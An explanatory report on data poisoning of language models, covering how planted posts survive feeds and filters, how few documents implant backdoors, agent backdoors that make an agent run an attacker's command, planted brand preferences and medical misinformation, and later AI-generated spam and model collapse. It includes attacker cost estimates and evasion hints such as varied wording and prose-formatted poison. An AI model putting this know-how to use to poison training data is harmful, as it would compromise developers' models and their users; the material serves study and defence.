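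Breaking into the platform is the hardest of these routes, and an attempt may only partly succeed. In February 2023, an attacker tricked a Reddit employee into giving up login details and reached internal documents, code and some business systems. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Reddit found no sign that the attacker had breached the main systems that run the site.

But with a feed, unlike a crawl, an intruder who changes records inside the delivery system can alter the text the developer receives while the public site still shows the original. Readers and moderators won't see the change, so they can't report or remove it. The Polish story was false news about a war, on a public page, and it still took eight minutes to come down. A small change that only a paying customer's software receives could go unnoticed for far longer.

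### How many planted comments survive?

A post that gets onto a platform still has to survive the developer's own software. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, worked out how often this would happen to comments planted across the open web. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

inclusion = injectable × captured × not filtered

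A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after software extracts the plain text from the page. It counts as not filtered if the page then passes the developer's quality checks. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

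The third step used the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Simple rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed an automatic quality score. Together the filters let through about 5.5%. So the chance of inclusion is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 surviving documents, the number that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments. At a survival rate of 0.13445%, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013445). They consider 100,000 to a million attempts feasible for automated commenting software.

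The figure of 186,000 attempts overstates the protection because it assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and 96.6% of those pages had no comments. An attacker who skips them needs only about 6,300 attempts. But not every comment section is open to strangers. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. The others would take more work, and some may have protections against bots that a saved copy of the page doesn't show.

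Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

The filters did little to single out hostile text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this didn't significantly help. The likely reason is that the filters judge whole pages, so a hostile comment can pass if it sits under a good article.

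Outsiders can also pay to put text on someone else's site through automated adverts, but this route does not work. The researchers applied the same method to more than a million advert slots in the archive and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a person's browser opens the page.

### The same sum for a licensed feed

The figures from Graf and colleagues can also illustrate what happens in a feed, though nobody has measured this directly. If the platform delivers every post as a clean record, the first two probabilities are both 1 and only the filter can keep a post out. If the filter passes 5.5% of posts, an attacker would need to publish about 4,500 posts (250 ÷ 0.055) to get 250 into the training set.

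That makes a feed only slightly easier to poison when compared with the 6,300 attempts by someone who targets only pages with comments. This comparison is fairer than the one with 186,000, which makes the feed look about forty times easier to poison.

Moderators change the number more. If they remove some hostile posts before delivery, the sum becomes

posts needed = 250 ÷ (share still up at delivery × share that passes the filter).

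In Carlini and colleagues' Wikipedia data, about 50% of reversions happened within five minutes and 90% within a day, which gives a rough idea of how fast removal can be. These percentages cover only reverted edits, so they leave out hostile edits that nobody noticed. The table therefore gives two cases, one in which moderators eventually catch every hostile post and one in which they catch half, at the same speed.

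| Time between posting and delivery | Posts needed if moderators catch all | Posts needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Five minutes | 9,100 | 6,100 |
| One day | 45,000 | 8,300 |

A day's delay makes the attack ten times as expensive if moderators catch everything, but less than twice as expensive if half the posts fool them. A developer that receives posts instantly can get the same benefit by acting on deletion messages until training starts.

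An organised business could publish even 45,000 posts. The Chinese marketing network that Tang and colleagues mapped had published more than 466,000 articles. However, the calculation assumes that each post is caught or missed independently, and moderators who catch one post often ban the account and remove all its other posts.

The filter figure is the weakest part of the illustration because it comes from a single open pipeline and describes whole web pages. A short post that passed the filter as part of a long article might fail a minimum-length rule on its own. Removing duplicates also matters more in a feed. It made no difference in the simulation, presumably because each comment was on a different page. In a feed, identical posts are identical records, and ordinary software will drop all but one. The attacker would have to vary the wording, which a language model can do easily.

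Other differences favour the attacker. The English check removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, but it would remove very little from an English-language forum. Without that step, the filter passes about 13.6% and the attacker needs only about 1,800 posts. A developer is also unlikely to pay $60 million a year for text and discard 94.5% of it. If it trusts the licensor enough to keep half the posts, the attacker would need 500 posts with no moderation, or 5,000 if moderators removed 90% first.

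Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training, which removes backdoors much more often than opinions. When Graf and colleagues rewrote planted text this way, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but a backdoor's trigger survived in only 6.7%. With the original 5.5% filter and no moderation, rewriting would raise the number of posts needed for a backdoor from 4,500 to about 68,000.

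## How little poisoned data is enough to change a model?

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever it sees a trigger, even when it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens. Other attacks seem to need more poisoned data, or fade before the model reaches users. In the experiments so far, a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command was strong only at a dose roughly 200 times larger, and post-training erased most of a planted preference for one brand.

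### The older view: an attacker needs a percentage

Until 2025, researchers usually measured how much data an attacker could poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker could poison 0.1%. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained each one on clean data to make it a chatbot. Only the pretraining data was poisoned, so any effect in the chatbot had survived post-training.

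The study tested four attacks. The most effective was a backdoor that made chatbots produce gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as a clean model's. Two other attacks also survived safety training. One was a backdoor that made the chatbot repeat private text from its prompt. The other, belief manipulation, shifted which products the chatbots preferred in comparisons and how they answered factual questions, such as whether California is larger than Texas. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training.

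Zhang and colleagues then tested lower poisoning rates, but only for the gibberish backdoor, because each new rate required pretraining every model again. The lowest rate with a clear effect was 0.001%, or one poisoned token in every 100,000.

If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are fairly safe. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or some 20 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted in their simulation. Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was still practical. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. An attacker who made every one of those edits could therefore poison about 0.27% of the whole dataset.

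The experiment couldn't show whether the percentage of poison mattered or the absolute amount, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison. Separating the two required changing the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed.

### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a computing budget. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion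 tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data.

That makes eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each one, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with each amount, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor again made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they judged that an increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every combination with 250 or 500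 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor worked equally well in both, even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the larger model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

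Extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison. One possible reason, which Souly and colleagues point out, is that larger models learn more from each example. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also survived when they trained a model of the same size on twice as much clean data. Another likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so even a billion more clean documents wouldn't counteract what the model learns about it from the 250 poisoned ones.

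To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, the researchers tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. Starting from the halfway copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they resumed training with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. At every rate, the backdoor's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

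Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. In that experiment, it took more poisoned examples to change the model when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, possibly because the model had fewer separate adjustments in which to learn the pattern. A developer that shuffles a feed into the rest of its data will scatter an attacker's posts across many batches, which is the arrangement where the attacker needs the fewest.

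Souly and colleagues measured these backdoors before post-training, and they say they did not test whether the backdoors would survive a realistic version of it. They therefore showed that 250 documents can change a pretrained model, but not that the change would persist in a chatbot that people use.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer still

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern, with fewer poisoned examples, in fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses requests paired with good answers. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when given a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

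They also gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The formula they fitted to the results was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p),

where n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples. As p rises, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero, so the success rate climbs towards 86%. The formula implies that an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more clean data costs the attacker four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the figures are useful mainly for how little they move.

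The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on the developer's settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number barely changes with the amount of clean data, not that it is the same for every model and training recipe.

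For a developer that turns forum threads into fine-tuning examples, these figures are more worrying than the figure of 250. An attacker with a few established accounts could get a hundred answers accepted fairly easily. But developers select fine-tuning data much more strictly than pretraining data, often by hand, and the attacker can't choose which threads they pick.

### Planted preferences mostly fade

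Marketers and propagandists already plant text on these platforms, and their aims are closer to belief manipulation than to a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments survive a developer's filters, and also trained models to see what effect the surviving comments would have.

The experiment used three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), with 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the first company. For each pair, 40 went into the pretraining data and 20 were kept for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of their training tokens. The score is the share of test questions on which a model gives the answer favouring the first company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. An impartial model would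 score 50%, and the models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%.

After pretraining, a poisoning rate of 0.001% raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 52.5% to 63.7%, an increase of 11.2 points. A hundred times more poison raised it by 19.0 points, so the smaller dose had more than half the effect of the larger one.

After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, the 11.2 points fell to 2.3 and the 19.0 points to 2.6. With 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, differences this small are hard to tell from chance. The smallest model retained more, 7.4 of its 18.6 points at the highest rate, and the share retained fell as model size increased.

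Graf and colleagues report their results by poisoning rate, but the results can also be sorted by the amount of poisoned data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest. The token counts in this table are calculated from the ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Poison tokens (approx.) | Model | Poisoning rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after |
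|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The 65-million and 709-million models make the best comparison. At about 270,000 tokens of poison, they shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poisoning rate was ten times lower in the larger model. The same is true at about 2.7 million tokens. Before post-training, the amount of poison predicts the shift better than the percentage of poisoned data does, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Post-training breaks this pattern because it removes much more of the shift from the larger models.

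Parts of the experimental design make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. Filling 520,000 tokens with forty short texts means repeating each about 200 times, and ordinary software would drop exact copies from a feed. The main results also come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed those labels to make the text look more like ordinary prose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still shifted by 18.2 points after pretraining at the 0.1% rate, but the shift disappeared after post-training.

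Belief manipulation can still do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that a consistent bias survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used a different fine-tuning mixture and a second round of training on people's preferences between answers. The two studies differ on how much survives, and neither tested the mixtures that commercial developers use. No single user would notice a shift of two percentage points, but a seller could benefit from two more recommendations in every hundred across millions of conversations.

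### Agents that run an attacker's command

A backdoor in an agent can do more damage than one in a chatbot, because an agent takes actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make a finished agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

The researchers built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, and trained them on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and command-line tasks that software graded. The result was an agent that turns a user's request into commands for the computer to execute.

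The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, the file-path trigger made the 4-billion-parameter agent issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The average success rate in a single attempt was 50.9%. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk in one user's session, while the 32-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who expects the trigger to come up many times and needs to succeed only once. On about 7% of prompts, the agent never issued the command in 32 attempts. That would almost never happen if every attempt on every prompt had a 50% chance of success,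 so the backdoor must have worked much more reliably on some prompts than on others.

The rare-character trigger was far weaker, reaching 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% in one. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in the test prompts, so these results don't show that ordinary-looking triggers are nine times as dangerous. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is close to what the user wanted. For the rare characters, the researchers used unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The prompts alone can't explain the attack, since clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set.

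The attack succeeded more often on larger models. Given 32 attempts, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, but this one is more troubling because commercial agents run on much larger models.

Poisoned documents worked much better when they described the triggered behaviour in ordinary prose, like technical notes, than when they were sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. With the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, the conversations reached only 3.2% over 32 attempts. A filter that looks for chat transcripts inside web text would therefore catch the weaker attack and miss the stronger one. Forum posts and documentation pages are full of technical prose, so the format of the poisoned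 prose would not stand out in a feed.

The backdoor almost disappeared at doses below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues tested these lower doses on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-character trigger, training one model at each dose. In the comparable model at 0.1%, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts in 32 attempts and 4.0% in a single attempt. The rates were 0.8% and 0.04% at a dose of 0.01%, and 1.4% and 0.07% at 0.0005%. The researchers attribute the slightly higher rates at the smaller dose to chance. The backdoor did persist at 0.0005%, as they say, since the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, but an attacker would have to wait a long time for it to work.

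They also tried 250 documents, in five runs that covered all three sizes. None of them produced the attacker's command even once.

The strong file-path trigger was not tested on the 4-billion-parameter model between 250 poisoned documents and the full 0.1%, which was about 500,000 documents, so it could start to work anywhere in that range. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 poisoned documents left no effect after post-training.

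Repeated runs also gave very different results. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the rare-character trigger at 0.1% ended between 0.3% and 9.4%. Another run with a model of the same size reached 20.8%, despite a lower poisoning rate and a tenth as many poisoned documents in a smaller dataset. The stronger backdoor may be due to chance or to the smaller amount of clean text. With variation this large, single runs aren't enough to determine how much poison an agent backdoor needs.

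### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models became more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks.

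A poisoning rate of 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, including computer code and novels, but false posts about one drug compete only with the other text about that drug. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common terms, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. A few hundred false posts could therefore make up much of the text about an obscure medicine, even if they were a tiny part of the dataset.

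Later work mostly repeats the finding rather than testing it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review for health systems, cites the 0.001% figure as evidence of real clinical danger but adds no experiment. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o largely kept its scores on medical benchmarks after being fine-tuned on poisoned medical data. This supports Alber and colleagues' finding that benchmarks are poor at revealing this kind of poisoning, but it doesn't test whether 0.001% of pretraining data is enough to poison a model.

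### The same dose, different results

These experiments are easier to compare by token count than by percentages or document counts. Documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Those in Hu and colleagues' study averaged about 200, so 250 contained only about 50,000. The failure to plant the agent backdoor with 250 documents therefore does not contradict the earlier result.

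| Experiment | Poison tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Works; measured before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: agent command, rare characters, 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% over 32 attempts, 0.07% in one; after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues: brand preference, 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | +11.2 points before post-training, +2.3 after |
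| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish, up to 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Works after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: agent command, rare characters, 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% over 32 attempts, 4.0% in one (same run series) |
| Hu and colleagues: agent command, file path, 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% over 32 attempts, 50.9% in one |

About half a million tokens broke one model's output completely, shifted another's preferences slightly and gave a third a backdoor that rarely activated. The results differed partly because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. The first model learned to produce gibberish, which is easy because any nonsense will do. The third, an agent, had to reproduce one exact web address inside a working command, in a format that none of the poisoned documents used.

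Post-training explains only some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training at a dose of a million tokens, only twice the dose at which the agent backdoor nearly vanished. The content of post-training may matter more than whether it happens. Clean chat data contains many balanced answers, which directly counteract a planted preference for Boeing, but nothing about what to do after a strange string of characters. This might also explain why larger models kept less of the brand preference and more of the agent backdoor, though nobody has tested that explanation.

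A trigger can also be too common to work. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) describes backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. One of the two models never learned one of the backdoors, because the last piece of its trigger was among the most frequent pieces in the clean data, and the natural pattern overwhelmed the planted one. A backdoor in a language model could fail the same way if its trigger were an everyday phrase. The company name in Hu and colleagues' file paths was ordinary enough to avoid suspicion, but presumably rare enough in web text for the poison to dominate the text that followed it.

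### Does the count or the percentage matter?

The success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues showed this for gibberish and language switching in pretraining, and for harmful compliance in fine-tuning. The brand-preference results fit this pattern up to the end of pretraining. For the agent backdoor, nobody has shown that the same number of poisoned examples works regardless of dataset size. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens in their main experiments, as Zhang and colleagues had, and their few runs on smaller datasets are too erratic to show whether the number or the share matters.

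Percentages do matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, which is what the Poison Fountain activists say they want. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupt, then measured how much worse the corrupted model predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law:

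damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained.

Under a standard argument, the exponent a should be 2. Training brings a model close to a minimum of its error on clean text, and a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to the poisoning rate. Near the minimum, the error rises only with the square of that distance, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. In their theory, these examples bring the exponent below 2, so small amounts of poison do more damage than the standard argument predicts.

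Even so, the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate falls, and a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens should have no noticeable effect on general quality. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that a constant number of poisoned documents can implant one. A developer that watches for a drop in overall quality will notice crude, high-volume poisoning, but a backdoor can be fully implanted without changing benchmark scores. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one.

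### What nobody has tested

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Dolma, the open dataset that Zhang and colleagues sampled, holds three trillion tokens, and 420,000 tokens would be 0.000014% of it. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant as the clean data grew twentyfold, which is good reason to expect it to stay constant at somewhat larger scales. Extending that to the leading commercial models is a guess. Hu and colleagues expect agents at that scale to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, based on a trend across three small models.

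These experiments also put the poison straight into the training set, so it never had to get past a forum's moderators. No study has followed the same posts from a live platform, through a licensed feed and a developer's filters, into a model and then measured that model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they estimated the poison's survival and its effect in separate experiments.

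The earlier estimate that an attacker might need 4,500 posts to get 250 past a filter counts each post as one document. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a typical comment has perhaps 50. If the total amount of poisoned text is what matters, matching their 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments that get past the filter, so the attacker would need to post roughly 150,000. If the number of separate encounters with poisoned text is what matters, 250 short comments might be enough. The batch experiment suggests that encounters matter, but nobody has varied the length of the documents while keeping everything else the same.

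When the model sees the poison during training could help or hurt the attacker. The main pretraining experiments spread the poison evenly, but a developer that updates a model with the latest feed data may present recent posts together, near the end. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues found that poison placed at the end worked when there were 100 or more examples but not when there were 20. It had little effect when the learning rate fell steadily during the run, as it usually does in practice. But many developers now finish pretraining by repeating data from their best sources. If a licensed feed is among them, the model will see each hostile post several times, and deduplication software won't prevent this because the developer repeats the data deliberately.

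Developers could answer much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones persist in the finished model. With a licensor's help, a developer could post the harmless backdoor text on the platform, so that it goes through the same moderation, delivery and filtering as any other post.

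## What does AI-generated spam do to a model that trains on it?

Most of the machine-written text in a feed, unlike poison or paid promotion aimed at AI answers, wasn't written to change a model. Someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum to collect votes, or a student has one draft a paragraph for Wikipedia. In large volumes this text still does harm, because a model that trains on it picks up chatbots' mistakes and sees less of the rare knowledge that only people have written down. Model collapse, in which models gradually degrade from such training, is unlikely as long as the developer keeps its older human-written text, but that text can't cover anything new.

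### How much machine text do the platforms carry?

Hardly anyone labels machine-written posts, so researchers estimate their number with detectors. Some detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Any of these detectors can flag human text (a false positive) or miss machine text (a false negative).

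The newest figures for Reddit come from the company that sells the detector Pangram. Between April and June 2026, it classed 3% of posts of 50 to 250 words and 13% of longer posts as fully AI-generated, according to The Decoder. The company claims a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but the detector probably misses some AI-generated text, so the true shares could be higher. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only posts read by users of Pangram's browser extension who agreed to share their results, according to PPC Land.

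Academic studies of earlier years found less machine-generated text. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined nine million comments posted in 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if it had at least 250 tokens and Fast-DetectGPT put the probability of machine authorship at 99% or more. Machine text was marginal overall and peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023. This strict threshold should keep false positives rare, but it also misses a lot of machine text, so these numbers are closer to a minimum.

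A small measured share of AI-generated text is hard to interpret without the detector's error rate. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written Reddit text in testing. It also flagged about 1.3% of Reddit text from the months before ChatGPT's release, when almost none was machine-generated. The flagged share of Reddit text rose after the release but stayed lower than on Medium and Quora.

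Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. They ran a detector on 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25, in practical-advice and hobby communities. If the detector makes the same errors throughout, they cancel out of the comparison. The share of machine-written posts rose 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, while comments showed no such difference. But machine text that spread equally through both groups would cancel out too, so the study can't be used to estimate the total. From all this evidence, a reasonable guess is that a few percent of recent posts, and perhaps a tenth of the long ones, are machine-written.

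*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two detectors, each set to flag 1% of articles that predate ChatGPT. It found significant machine-written content in 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, according to The Signpost (2024). This figure is a lower bound because the method subtracts the flags expected on human-written articles but does not adjust for machine-written articles the detectors missed.

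More recent evidence covers only some of the contributors. Wiki Education recruits about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, many of them students. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) covers 3,078 new articles from its programmes, of which the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178, or 5.8%. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that a cited source didn't contain the claim attached to it. Such unsupported claims are a more immediate danger to a model than collapse, because a fluent sentence with a respectable citation will pass most quality filters.

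Wiki Education began warning participants in mid-2025. In its student programme, the share of added text flagged as AI-generated has since fallen from a peak that spring to just above 10%, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Most flags are on drafts and exercises, not live articles, and the organisation says it has no good way to assess false negatives. English Wikipedia's editors banned adding chatbot text in March 2026, except for translation and light copyediting.

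The figures for question-and-answer sites are older. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 230,000 answers posted between November 2022 and April 2023 on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The detector rated 3.6% of the answers more than 90% likely to be machine-written. That figure is not corrected for false positives. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of human answers, as the Reddit detector did, nearly half the flags would be mistakes.

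In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted 56 words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, without using AI detectors. From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. None of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words rose by more than about 7%. The increase was concentrated on sites where people seldom edit their answers, and the most heavily edited third of sites showed no increase. However, word counts can't be converted into a share of machine-written answers, and Liu left out Stack Overflow. Neither study goes beyond March 2024, so a developer that licenses Stack Overflow today has little evidence of how much of it is machine-written.

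### What people upload and what people notice

The contents of a licensed feed can be very different from what its users see. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer identifies the tracks with its own detector, but the announcement doesn't give the detector's error rate. Deezer keeps the tracks out of recommendations but has so far left them in the catalogue.

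AI-generated tracks that a listener could hardly notice in months of using Deezer would affect a developer that trained on the whole catalogue, because a track that nobody has played counts as much as a hit unless the developer weights them differently. Pangram's Reddit figures measure something more like Deezer's share of streams than its share of uploads, since they count posts that people came across, while the feed also includes posts that nobody reads. Reddit is unlikely to be anywhere near half machine-written, because uploading music can earn royalties and most forum posts earn nothing, but readers can't reliably judge how much of the feed is machine-written from what they see on the site.

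### How a model loses rare cases

Model collapse is the decline in quality that occurs when successive generative models train on the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three sources of error: a limited number of samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training. The effect of limited samples is the easiest to calculate.

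Suppose a forum has 1,000 human posts about a boiler. In 990 of them the pump has failed, and in 10 the cause is a rare fault in a valve. A model trains on the posts and learns these proportions perfectly, then writes 100 new posts. Each has a 1% chance of describing the valve fault, so the chance that none of them does is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the next model trains only on those 100 posts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the valve fault. In that case, neither that model nor any later one in the chain can write about it. If a post or two does mention the fault, it could still be lost in the next round in the same way.

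| Rounds of machine-written posts | Chance the valve fault has vanished, if each round replaces the last | Lowest possible share of valve posts, if the 1,000 human posts stay in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.77% |

The pump failure is very unlikely to disappear over these rounds. The valve fault keeps its 1% share when averaged over many runs, because it becomes more common in some of them, but once it reaches zero in a run, it can't come back. Real models' output tends to contain too many of the most likely cases and too few of the unlikely ones, according to *Future of AI Models* (2025), so rare facts start to disappear sooner than they do in this ideal model.

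Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data. A developer could easily miss early collapse because a test made of common questions would not detect it.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

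Many researchers now think the early warnings were too broad, and the last column of the table shows why. If the human posts stay in the training set, posts about the valve fault become a smaller share of it but can't disappear. Even after ten rounds in which no machine-written post mentions the fault, 10 of the 2,000 posts (0.5%) still do.

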